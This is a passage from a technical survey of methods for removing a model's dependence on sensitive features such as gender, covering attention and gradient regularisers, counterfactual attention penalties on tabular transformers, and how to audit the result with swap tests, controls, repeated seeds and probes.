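Li and colleagues added the dependence by adjusting a detector's score, so their models may be easier or harder to audit than ones that learned a bias in training. The benchmark also doesn't test attention heatmaps. A hiring audit can still use the same idea. Before reporting that a model ignores gender, an auditor can add 0.05 to the score of every application with "he" in it and check that the swap test detects the difference.

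## Penalising attention to remove dependence on a sensitive feature

A developer who finds that a hiring model depends on gender can retrain it with an attention regulariser, a term that increases the training loss when the attention weights show an unwanted pattern. Training then reduces the pattern, but the term does not measure how the output changes when the applicant's gender changes. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) found that models could give gendered words little attention and still use them, and that the heatmaps misled readers. A developer who uses any attention regulariser for this purpose is therefore assuming that reducing the pattern also reduces the dependence.

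### Spreading attention over more words

Hate-speech classifiers often label harmless sentences such as "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as hateful because they mention a group. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, link such errors to tokens that attend to few other tokens. Their regulariser rewards high entropy, a measure of how evenly a token spreads its attention. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$, averaged over heads, then

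$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha \sum_\ell H^\ell$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classification loss, $H^\ell$ is the mean entropy of the tokens in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The method applies softmax a second time to the averaged weights before computing the entropy, which makes the penalty much less sensitive than the formula suggests. In a text of 20 tokens, the highest possible entropy is $\ln 20 = 3.00$. A token that puts all its attention on itself still has an entropy of 2.95, so $\alpha$ has to compensate for a very narrow range of entropies.

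Attanasio and colleagues tested BERT on artificial sentences that put each identity term into the same hateful and harmless templates. For English misogyny detection, the average AUROC for telling apart hateful and harmless sentences that mention the same term rose from 71.0% to 80.1%. For Italian, it rose only from 47.3% to 48.6%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

This AUROC can miss a classifier's dependence on a term. If a classifier added 0.3 to the score of every sentence containing "woman", those sentences would stay in the same order and the AUROC wouldn't change. A related measure compares harmless sentences that contain the term with hateful sentences that don't, so the same shift would lower it. This measure rose from 66.6% to 75.2% for English, which is better evidence that the classifier depends less on the term itself.

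The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a list of sensitive words. A competing method that reduces the importance of listed identity terms reached 78.1% on the first measure, but only 68.6% after Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from its list.

However, evenly spread attention doesn't stop a model from using a particular word. Wiegreffe and Pinter's IMDb classifier with uniform weights had the highest possible entropy and still predicted well, so it must have used the words in the reviews. Raising the entropy can even increase attention to gendered words. If "she" has a weight of 0.01 in a biography of 20 tokens, even attention would raise it to 0.05. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) changes the entropy after training instead, and measures the effect on gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa.

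### Giving different groups equal attention

*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (Dong and Quan, 2026) describes a more targeted regulariser by Gaci and colleagues (2022). It penalises differences in ordinary words' attention to words for different demographic groups. For example, "engineer" should attend to "she" as much as to "he".

A model can pay equal attention to "he" and "she" and still treat them differently, because their value vectors can differ. Suppose "engineer" puts a weight of 0.2 on either pronoun, and the value vectors contribute 1 per unit of weight for "he" and −1 for "she". The penalty is zero, but "he" contributes 0.2 and "she" contributes −0.2.

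### Attention penalties for photographs and brain scans

An image has no gendered word to compare, so a developer first has to find the gender cues. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention*, wanted a model that recognises grey hair in celebrity photographs without using cues such as lipstick. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a separate model to predict gender well and hair colour badly.
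2. In each photograph, find the three patches, out of 196, that receive the most attention in the gender model. Alter them so that its gender prediction gets worse but its hair prediction does not.
3. Train the final model on both versions of each photograph, with a penalty on the difference between their attention weights.

If $x$ is the original photograph and $x'$ the altered one, the third step minimises

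$$\lambda_1 E(x) + \lambda_2 E(x') + \lambda_3 D(x, x')$$

where $E$ is the usual classification loss for hair colour, $D$ measures how far apart the attention weights for the two versions are, and the $\lambda$s set the strength of each part. The table shows the gaps between men and women. Here the equalised odds gap is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Training method | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Accuracy |
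|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.319 | 0.276 | 90.3% |
| Full method | 0.234 | 0.256 | 91.0% |
| Full method without the attention penalty | 0.287 | 0.293 | 89.9% |
| Masking the patches with the most attention in the gender model | 0.262 | 0.288 | 90.4% |

The attention penalty seems to help, since both gaps are larger without it. But the method never requires the two versions to get the same score. The experiment also compares outcomes for different people, so it doesn't show whether changing the gender cues in a photograph would change the model's prediction. Even a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap if grey hair were more common among the men in the photographs.

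Qiang and colleagues say masking gives weaker results because it relies on attention weights alone. Their method also uses attention to choose the patches, so it can miss a gender cue that receives little attention.

Yang and Li (2025), in *NeuroLIP*, work with brain scans and short texts that give each person's diagnosis, sex and age. Their model computes how much each text token attends to each part of the scan. They reward a large distance between the attention of the diagnosis token and that of a sensitive token, such as sex:

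$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{attn}} = \| A_{\text{disease}} - A_{\text{sensitive}} \|_2$$

Training subtracts a small multiple of this distance from the loss. This assumes that if the two tokens attend to different regions, the diagnosis won't draw on information about sex. But training can increase the distance by moving only the sex token's attention. If both tokens start with weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) over three regions and the sex token moves to (0, 0, 1), the distance rises from 0 to 1.21, while the diagnosis token still places 80% of its attention on the first region.

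This loss had mixed effects. On a set of ADHD scans, adding it alone reduced the equalised odds gap between the sexes from 12.3 to 9.1 percentage points but slightly increased the demographic parity gap, from 9.3 to 9.5. Yang and Li got better results by also training the model *not* to match scans with the sensitive token. Without the loss, this training reduced the equalised odds gap to 8.2 points and the demographic parity gap to 7.9. Using both gave gaps of 6.2 and 8.6 points, respectively.

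### Penalising the output's response instead

A developer can avoid these assumptions by penalising how the output responds to the sensitive feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient of the output with respect to inputs that someone has marked as irrelevant. For one sensitive column $s$, their penalty for a single person is

$$\Big( \frac{\partial}{\partial s} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k \Big)^2$$

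where $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached only 55% accuracy on the test images. With a penalty on the gradients in the square, accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on images without squares.

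The gradient penalty covers only very small changes to the input, and swapping the gender is a large change. Suppose a model codes gender as $g = 0$ or $1$ and its output includes the term $3g^2 - 2g^3$. The term's slope is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, but swapping the gender changes the term from 0 to 1. Ross and colleagues describe their gradients as first-order explanations for this reason.

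A yes-or-no decision brings a further problem. If $p$ is the predicted probability and $z$ is the raw score before $\sigma$, the expression inside the brackets equals

$$(1 - 2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial s}$$

and vanishes at $p = 0.5$, however strongly the score depends on gender. With a threshold of 0.5, those are the applicants whose decisions a swap is most likely to change. Penalising $\partial z / \partial s$ directly would avoid this.

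Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, use full swaps. They first estimate $\tau$, the causal effect of a feature on the correct label, and then train the model's response to match it:

$$\big[ \big(f(x) - f(x')\big) - \tau \big]^2$$

Here $x'$ is a copy of the input with the feature changed. If $\tau$ is zero, the penalty is the squared effect of that change.

The method's weak point is the estimate of $\tau$. In a set of tweets, Kumar and colleagues expected the author's race to have no effect on a tweet's sentiment. Their two estimates of the effect were 0.01 and 0.02 when race and sentiment were uncorrelated in the data, but 0.31 and 0.37 when the two matched in 99% of tweets. A model that met a target of 0.31 exactly would still depend on race. Even so, the method left less dependence on race than any of the alternatives they tested. They also prove that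 for a simple linear classifier, the estimates only need to rank the features' effects roughly correctly. If a decision should not depend on a feature, the developer can skip the estimate and set $\tau$ to zero.

The same experiment shows that accuracy is a poor substitute for a swap test. One competing method had the best average accuracy across groups of tweets, but when Kumar and colleagues changed the race, its predictions changed more than those of an ordinarily trained model.

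### Comparing attention across swapped copies

Since developers can penalise swap effects in the output, they need a reason to penalise attention instead. Dong and Quan say that in preliminary experiments a penalty on the output did remove the effect of swaps but substantially reduced the model's performance, because it also constrained the layers after attention. They give no figures for this. Their alternative, Counterfactual Attention Regularization (CAR), compares the attention weights for a person with those for copies of the same person that have every possible value of the sensitive feature:

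$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAR}}(x) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \big\| A(x_r, s)_{:,\sigma} - A(x_r, s_i)_{:,\sigma} \big\|_2^2$$

Here $s$ is the person's actual value in the sensitive column, $s_1, \dots, s_C$ are the possible values, and $x_r$ is the rest of the form. The subscript $\sigma$ denotes the attention weights from all the columns to the sensitive column. Suppose a form has three columns and two age groups. If the three weights on age are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the actual age group and (0.4, 0.3, 0.4) for the other, the squared distance is $0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05$. The copy with the actual age group adds 0, so the penalty is $0.05/2 = 0.025$.

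Running the model on every copy is slow. Dong and Quan therefore add all the possible values to the form as extra columns and compute all the attention weights in one pass. The extra columns share the parameters of the real sensitive column, and the model discards these columns before it makes its prediction. On an insurance dataset, using a single pass shortened each round of training from 53 to 14 seconds.

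The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{perf}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAR}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{perf}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The published rule sets $\lambda$ to 10 to the power of the ratio between the two losses on the first batch. With losses of 0.5 and 0.01, this would give $10^{50}$, so the exponent was probably meant to be the logarithm of the ratio.

### Rebuilding the transformer to close the bypass

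Dong and Quan applied CAR to FT-Transformer, a standard transformer for tables, and to a model of their own. In FT-Transformer, information about the sensitive feature can reach the output without affecting the penalty, either through a residual connection or through a value vector that differs between groups while the attention weights stay the same.

Their own model, FCorrTransformer, closes both routes. It has no residual connection around the attention step. Each column becomes a single number $e_j$ instead of a long vector, and the same number serves as query, key and value. With $p$ columns, the attention step is

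$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{e e^\top}{\sqrt{p}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A e$$

so a column can't pass on different content for two groups while its key stays the same.

Dong and Quan tested both models on three datasets. The first has a million bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. The sensitive feature is the customer's age, split into nine groups. The second has 235,636 business insurance policies. The models predict the claim amount, and the sensitive feature is the business's credit score. The third is Adult, a standard set of census records for predicting income. The table shows test results without and with CAR.

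| Dataset and model | Swap effect | Gap between groups | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud, standard | 0.0796 → 0.0647 | 0.097 → 0.090 | 0.896 → 0.895 |
| Bank fraud, rebuilt | 0.0734 → 0.0000 | 0.100 → 0.086 | 0.893 → 0.891 |
| Insurance, standard | 187.49 → 55.97 | 140.32 → 53.03 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Insurance, rebuilt | 92.76 → 0.00 | 113.62 → 59.47 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Adult, standard | 0.1362 → 0.1150 | 0.191 → 0.202 | 0.901 → 0.900 |
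| Adult, rebuilt | 0.1013 → 0.0001 | 0.177 → 0.190 | 0.913 → 0.899 |

The gap is the largest difference in average output between any two groups. Ranking quality is AUROC for the bank fraud and Adult datasets and the Gini index for the insurance dataset. Higher is better for both metrics.

In the standard model, 81% of the swap effect remained on the fraud data and 30% on the insurance data. The bypass is probably the reason, although the penalty may also not have reached zero. Dong and Quan report that restoring the residual connection in their own model largely cancelled the effect of CAR.

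The effect on performance varied by dataset. On the fraud data, AUROC hardly changed. At the fixed decision threshold, the rebuilt model with CAR caught 27.8% of the fraud instead of 23.5%, but it also flagged 1.30% of honest applicants instead of 0.94%. On Adult, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.7%. On the insurance data, the Gini index fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which matters to an insurer that has to tell high risks from low ones. A low swap effect is only useful if the model has some predictive power. A plain feed-forward network that Dong and Quan trained on the insurance data had no swap effect because it predicted 202.40 for every business.

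### How to read the swap effect

Dong and Quan measure the swap effect with the Wasserstein distance between two sets of predictions. When the sets are the same size, this is the average absolute difference between entries of the same rank after sorting each set. If one applicant's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after a swap and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the sorted lists are identical and the distance is zero, although both scores changed by 0.4. The distance is at most the mean absolute change per person and can be much smaller.

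The published formula also sums the results across groups instead of averaging them. If the code follows the formula, the insurance figure of 187.49 for seven credit classes corresponds to an average distance of about 27 per policy. The average claim in the data is about 218 per policy, so the effect is substantial but much smaller than it looks. Comparisons between models on the same dataset are unaffected.

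For the rebuilt model, there is a separate reason to believe that the effect on individuals is close to zero. The extra columns share a softmax with the real ones, so the penalty compares two fractions with the same denominator:

$$\frac{\exp(e_j e_\sigma / \sqrt{p})}{Z_j} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\exp(e_j e_{\sigma'} / \sqrt{p})}{Z_j}$$

Unless $e_j$ is zero, these are equal only if $e_\sigma = e_{\sigma'}$. The model therefore has to give every age group the same number to bring the penalty to zero.

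This argument has a gap, because the penalty can be zero while the model still depends on age. Before the attention step, the model normalises the columns by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation and multiplying each column by a learned factor. If the factor for age is zero, the age column is the same for everyone and the penalty is zero. But the original age value still shifts the mean that the model subtracts from all the other columns. The measured swap effects suggest that the model did not depend on age in this way here. A developer could rule it out by excluding the sensitive column when calculating the mean and standard deviation.

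### What the method adds to deleting the column

A model that gives every age group the same number gets no information about age from the age column. Deleting the column has the same result and guarantees a swap effect of zero for every applicant, without a penalty or a new architecture.

Dong and Quan argue that deleting the column is worse than using CAR, but their test on the fraud data provides only weak evidence for this. Their model's AUROC was 0.883 with the column deleted and 0.891 with CAR. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare fraud cases, was slightly higher with deletion, at 0.148 compared with 0.145. They report a single figure for each model, with no repeated runs or error bars, so such small differences may be due to chance.

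They also report smaller differences between age groups with CAR, but give the figures for deletion only on the training data. On that data, the demographic parity gap was 0.077 with deletion and 0.046 with CAR, and the equal opportunity gap was 0.65 and 0.23 respectively. CAR's advantage may not carry over to new applicants, because its gaps rose to 0.086 and 0.71 on the test data. The equal opportunity gaps on the test data are also very unreliable. They were 0.8571 without CAR and 0.7143 with it, which are 6/7 and 5/7, so they probably depend on an age group with only seven fraud cases. If so, the improvement amounts to one applicant.

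If the penalty reaches zero, the two approaches allow the same set of final models, so any lasting advantage of CAR would have to come from what happens during training. Early access to the age column may lead training to a better solution, but showing this would require repeated runs of both methods.

CAR does let modellers choose how much dependence to allow, which deletion doesn't. When Dong and Quan increased $\lambda$ on the fraud data, the swap effect fell fairly steadily. They suggest that a regulator might require no dependence in insurance pricing but tolerate some in customer retention. This flexibility is not useful when a decision isn't supposed to depend on the feature at all.

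### What happens to proxies

Dong and Quan object to deletion mainly because other columns can act as proxies for the deleted one. An insurer that deletes the credit score may still have mortgage payment history, credit limits and the age of the customer's credit, which together reveal much the same information. But CAR penalises only the attention on the sensitive column. Once that column contributes no information, training rewards the use of proxies just as it would after deletion.

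The synthetic data used to test CAR show how large the remaining difference in approval rates can be. The sensitive feature $X_1$ matches a useful feature $X_2$ 70% of the time. A second useful feature, $X_3$, is independent of both and equals 1 half the time. The correct answer is "yes" with probability 80% if $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both 1, and 20% otherwise. CAR reduced the swap effect from 0.0085 to zero. The most accurate model predicts "yes" exactly when $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both 1, so it never uses $X_1$, but it still approves $0.7 \times 0.5 = 35\%$ of the people with $X_1 = 1$ and $0.3 \times 0.5 = 15\%$ of the others.

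On the insurance data, Dong and Quan say that CAR moved attention away from the insurer's own risk classes, which correlate strongly with the credit score, and towards features such as negative keywords found online. They base this on the diagonal of the attention table before softmax, where the entry for column $j$ is $e_j^2/\sqrt{p}$. That entry depends only on the size of the column's number, $e_j$, so it can be large even if the later layers ignore the column. To find out whether the model uses the risk classes less, they would have to change those classes and record the effect on the predictions.

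The gaps between groups don't support a general claim about proxies either. They fell on the fraud and insurance data but rose slightly on Adult. On the fraud data, versions of the rebuilt model with one, three and five attention layers all had a swap effect of zero, but their demographic parity gaps were 0.086, 0.179 and 0.063.

To close such a gap, a developer has to restrict the proxy itself, which can remove information the task needs. In the synthetic data, the best model without $X_1$ is right 80% of the time. If the developer also removes $X_2$, the gap disappears, but accuracy falls to 65%, the same as a model that rejects everyone.

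## Judging whether a regulariser has removed the dependence

A developer who has trained a hiring model with a penalty can check the result in six steps: state the claim, choose a measure, compare with other models, repeat the training, test on shifted data and report the accuracy lost. Probes can add evidence, but they are easy to misread.

### State the claim

"The model is no longer biased" is too vague to test. The table lists more precise claims.

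| Claim | What refutes it | What can still be true if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not depend directly on gender | Swapping the gender changes a score | Proxies give men and women different outcomes |
| The model does not use a named proxy | Changing that proxy alone changes a score | The model uses other proxies |
| The internal vectors hold no trace of gender | A probe recovers gender better than guessing would | Swapping the gender changes individual scores |

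To see how the last entry is possible, suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply for jobs, with half of each group applying in sales and half in engineering. Suppose also that the model's last vector is a single number, which is 1 for women in sales and men in engineering, and −1 for everyone else. Half the men and half the women have a 1, so no probe can recover gender from the number. But swapping an applicant's gender changes the number's sign, which changes the score.

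The claim also needs a population and a tolerance, such as a mean swap effect below 0.01 among applicants for sales jobs.

### Choose a measure that training did not optimise

If a penalty targets attention to "she", a fall in that attention shows only that training reduced what the penalty targeted. The developer needs a separate measure of dependence, such as the swap effect, and can plant a known dependence to check that the measure detects it.

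Adversarial training shows how misleading the optimised measure can be. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a recurrent encoder $h$ on tweets. A classifier $c$ used its vectors to predict a task label $y$, such as positive or negative sentiment, while an adversary $a$ tried to predict the author's race, gender or age, $z$. Training rewarded the encoder when the adversary failed:

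$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)), y) - L(a(h(x)), z)$$

In the race experiment, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never seen. The table shows the new probes' accuracy for each pair of task and attribute.

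| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. One possible reason is that the adversary had to learn from an encoder that kept changing, while the new probe learned from a fixed one. Five adversaries at once reduced the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. A larger adversary sometimes made things worse. When the adversary had 5,000 hidden units, the new probe recovered age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly more than with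 no adversary.

### Compare with other models

The developer should compare the regularised model with three others. The first is trained without the penalty, to measure how much dependence there was to remove. The second is trained without the feature, to check whether the penalty works better than deleting the feature. On the bank fraud data, deleting the age column did about as well as Dong and Quan's regulariser. The third is trained with the same penalty on random features, because a penalty can improve results for reasons unrelated to its target.

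Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found a clear case of this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They studied HINT and SCR, two penalties that train a model to base its answers about an image on the regions people consider relevant. Both penalties work on gradients, not attention weights. The common answers in the test set differed from those in the training set, so a model that had memorised the usual answer to each type of question would do badly. They then retrained the models with irrelevant or random regions as the target.

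| Regions that the penalty favoured | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed in every round of training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The gain of eight or nine points was real, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that it came from weakening the model's tendency to give the usual answers. It did not depend on the model using the right part of the image. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and a model trained with a crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, applied to just 1% of the data, reached 48.9% on the test set.

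In a hiring model, the control could penalise attention to random words that are about as frequent as the gendered pronouns and initially receive about as much attention. If this narrows the gap between men and women as much as penalising attention to the pronouns does, the choice of pronouns made no difference.

Some methods pass such a control. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to make face classifiers fairer by training them with labels for other attributes. They chose the attributes across which the classifier's accuracy varied most. Training with randomly chosen attributes left larger differences between men and women.

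### Repeat the training over several seeds

Two networks trained from different random seeds can differ in how much they depend on gender. A developer should therefore train each version several times and compare the difference between the means with its standard error. With $n$ seeds per version and standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{(s_a^2 + s_b^2)/n}}$$

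Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, added a penalty to several methods of training an image classifier and used three seeds for each. When they added it to ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 43.9% to 54.6%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.6, a gain of about 6.5 standard errors. With another training method and a larger network, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 62.6%, but the standard deviations were 5.9 and 8.1, so the gain was only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

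Single runs can be even more misleading. A one-seed comparison in the same paper gives 82.8% for a setting that averages 61.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.3. None of those three runs can have been more than about 2.7 points from the mean, so something besides the seed must have differed. The two experiments used different rules for choosing which saved version of the network to keep, and the difference in rules may have affected the score more than the penalty did.

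An employer will use one model, not an average, so the developer should also run the swap test on the model that will be deployed.

### Test where the correlation is absent or reversed

A model can depend on gender and still score well on data that resemble its training set. Suppose 80% of the suitable applicants in the training data are men and 80% of the unsuitable ones are women. A model that used only gender would be right 80% of the time on similar data, 50% of the time on a balanced test set, and 20% of the time on a set with the proportions reversed. A model that used neither gender nor anything correlated with it should do about equally well on all three.

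*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme version of this test. A network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. In training, a small box appeared at the bottom left whenever there was one cross and at the bottom right whenever there were two. The test images swapped the two positions. The ordinary network learned to use the box, and its AUROC on the swapped images fell to 0, meaning that it ranked every one-cross and two-cross pair in the wrong order.

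The researchers also trained a network on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses. This network could not learn what the box signified, and it did well on the reversed images. Yet its gradient-based heatmap still highlighted the box. In further experiments on medical scans, penalties improved accuracy on shifted data, but a network's performance was not strongly related to how closely its heatmaps matched the regions experts had marked.

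For a single number, a developer can use the spuriousness score from Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. It takes the accuracy of a model $f$ on the people who go against the usual pattern, here suitable women and unsuitable men, and compares it with that of a clean model, trained on only one gender so that it could not learn to use the difference:

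$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{minority})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{minority})} \right|$$

If the penalised model is right for 60% of these people and the clean model for 80%, the score is 0.25. On artificial texts in which the researchers could also change the feature directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of that change.

When a developer reverses the proportions by choosing different real applicants, the proxies for gender reverse as well. A fall in accuracy can therefore come from direct dependence on gender or from dependence on its proxies, and only a swap test can tell the two apart. A model that does better on the reversed set than on the ordinary one may have overcorrected and started to use gender in the opposite direction.

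### Report the accuracy lost

A useless model can look fair, like the insurance network that predicted the same amount for every business. Majumdar and colleagues describe a classifier that predicted "no bangs" for all 6,880 faces in a set of photographs, so the difference in equal opportunity between men and women was zero. Their own method found 800 of the 1,129 people with bangs, but it looked worse by that measure alone because the difference was 12.9 percentage points.

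Overall accuracy would not have clearly shown the problem either, because the useless classifier was right 83.6% of the time. If few applicants are suitable, a developer should also report what share of the suitable men and what share of the suitable women the model finds. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on the training data too, because a large drop there suggests that a penalty works by disrupting what the model learned.

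### What probes can and cannot show

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the feature, and a probe's failure shows only that this kind of probe found nothing. Suppose a component of the vector is 0 for every man, 1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half. Its average is the same for men and women, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from it, but a probe that squares it recovers gender perfectly.

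Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that all linear removal methods have this weakness. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the nonlinear version "largely an open problem". Simai and colleagues make some progress on it by training a network to compress each vector into one that is independent of the sensitive feature, but from which a decoder can rebuild the original when given the feature's value. They prove that if training fully achieves both aims, no probe can recover the feature, and as much other information as possible is kept. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will achieve them, and it assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the sensitive feature, whereas in hiring data, for example, work history and gender are usually correlated.

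*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a demanding check, testing whether a flexible probe can fit even its own training data. If it can't, the vectors for the different groups probably overlap. The check means little if the probe is too simple to fit the data even when the vectors don't overlap.

A probe's accuracy should also be compared with what it could achieve from the task label alone. If 80% of engineers in the data are men and 80% of nurses are women, a vector that records only the occupation lets a probe guess gender with 80% accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues trained models adversarially on pairs of sentences, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that the task label alone would allow. Their other tests showed that the models still used the feature, so reaching that level did not prove that the training had worked.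 Elazar and Goldberg avoided the problem by training and testing their probes on data in which the attribute was equally common under each task label.

### Removing a feature from the vectors

To find out whether a model *uses* a feature that a probe can read, a researcher can remove it from the vectors and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to find a direction $w$ in the vectors that predicts the feature, and then projected each vector $h$ so that it had no component in that direction:

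$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common answer, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Feature | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
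|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could easily detect phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. They suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

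The last two rows show a weakness of the method, because removing random directions also did a lot of damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three features. For the 45 parts of speech, the original procedure made 765 projections in vectors with 768 components, so little of the original vectors was left.

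They then tried two methods that need only one direction per category. One uses the differences between the categories' average vectors, and the other, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about the feature. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4% and 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

The newer methods do less damage, but they don't remove another problem, which Kumar and colleagues describe. When the feature is correlated with the task, a probe's direction tends to mix the two. Suppose a vector holds job skill $a$ and gender $g$, and a fair model accepts anyone with $a > 0$. Because skill and gender are correlated in the data, the gender probe learns the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Two applicants have the same skill of 0.5 but different genders:

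$$(0.5,\ 1) \to (-0.16,\ 0.12), \qquad (0.5,\ -1) \to (0.80,\ -0.60)$$

The model now rejects the first applicant and accepts the second. Removing "gender" has made a fair model depend on gender. A researcher who saw its accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that it had used gender all along. The difference between group averages would be slanted in the same way, and a control with random directions wouldn't reveal the error.

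Kumar and colleagues prove that probes can learn such slanted directions even when the feature alone would give perfect accuracy. They also tested the repeated projections on clean classifiers, which they had trained not to use the feature. On the sentence pairs, accuracy fell to chance whenever the feature and the label were correlated. On the artificial texts, stopping the process early left the classifier responding more strongly to the feature than it had at the start. They recommend running any removal method on a clean model first, since a sound method should leave such a model unchanged.

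### Twelve face attributes before and after a penalty

*BiasFlow* combines several of these checks. Deng and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men are rare. Their penalty pulls together the average vectors of men and women who have the same hair label:

$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\| \mu_{c,\,\text{male}} - \mu_{c,\,\text{not male}} \|^2}{d}$$

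Here $C$ is the number of labels and $d$ the length of the vectors. One of the paper's monitoring measures uses the same formula. In networks trained with GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, this measure fell from 0.074 to 0.000. Deng and colleagues say that the drop verifies the penalty but isn't independent evidence that the information is gone. The measure also depends on scale. Halving every vector and doubling the last layer's weights would cut it to a quarter without changing any predictions.

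As separate evidence, they froze the networks and trained linear probes for twelve attributes. The table shows the probes' accuracy without and with the penalty, for both GroupDRO and DebiAN, a method that looks for biases without group labels. The second column shows how strongly each attribute correlates with "male".

| Attribute | Correlation with "male" | GroupDRO | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|
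| Narrow eyes | 0.01 | 85.3% → 85.1% | 85.1% → 85.1% |
| Blurry | 0.03 | 95.5% → 94.9% | 95.3% → 95.0% |
| Straight hair | 0.06 | 81.3% → 79.4% | 80.1% → 79.0% |
| Pale skin | 0.08 | 96.0% → 95.8% | 96.0% → 95.8% |
| Mouth open | 0.10 | 74.2% → 73.9% | 74.3% → 61.2% |
| Brown hair | 0.11 | 85.8% → 85.5% | 86.0% → 82.7% |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.9% → 82.5% | 85.0% → 77.2% |
| Attractive | 0.30 | 77.6% → 68.7% | 77.7% → 65.3% |
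| Young | 0.44 | 83.7% → 80.1% | 83.5% → 77.6% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.68 | 85.5% → 70.2% | 86.2% → 65.5% |
| Wearing lipstick | 0.79 | 88.4% → 67.8% | 89.2% → 61.8% |
| Male | 1.00 | 92.5% → 72.2% | 92.8% → 65.2% |

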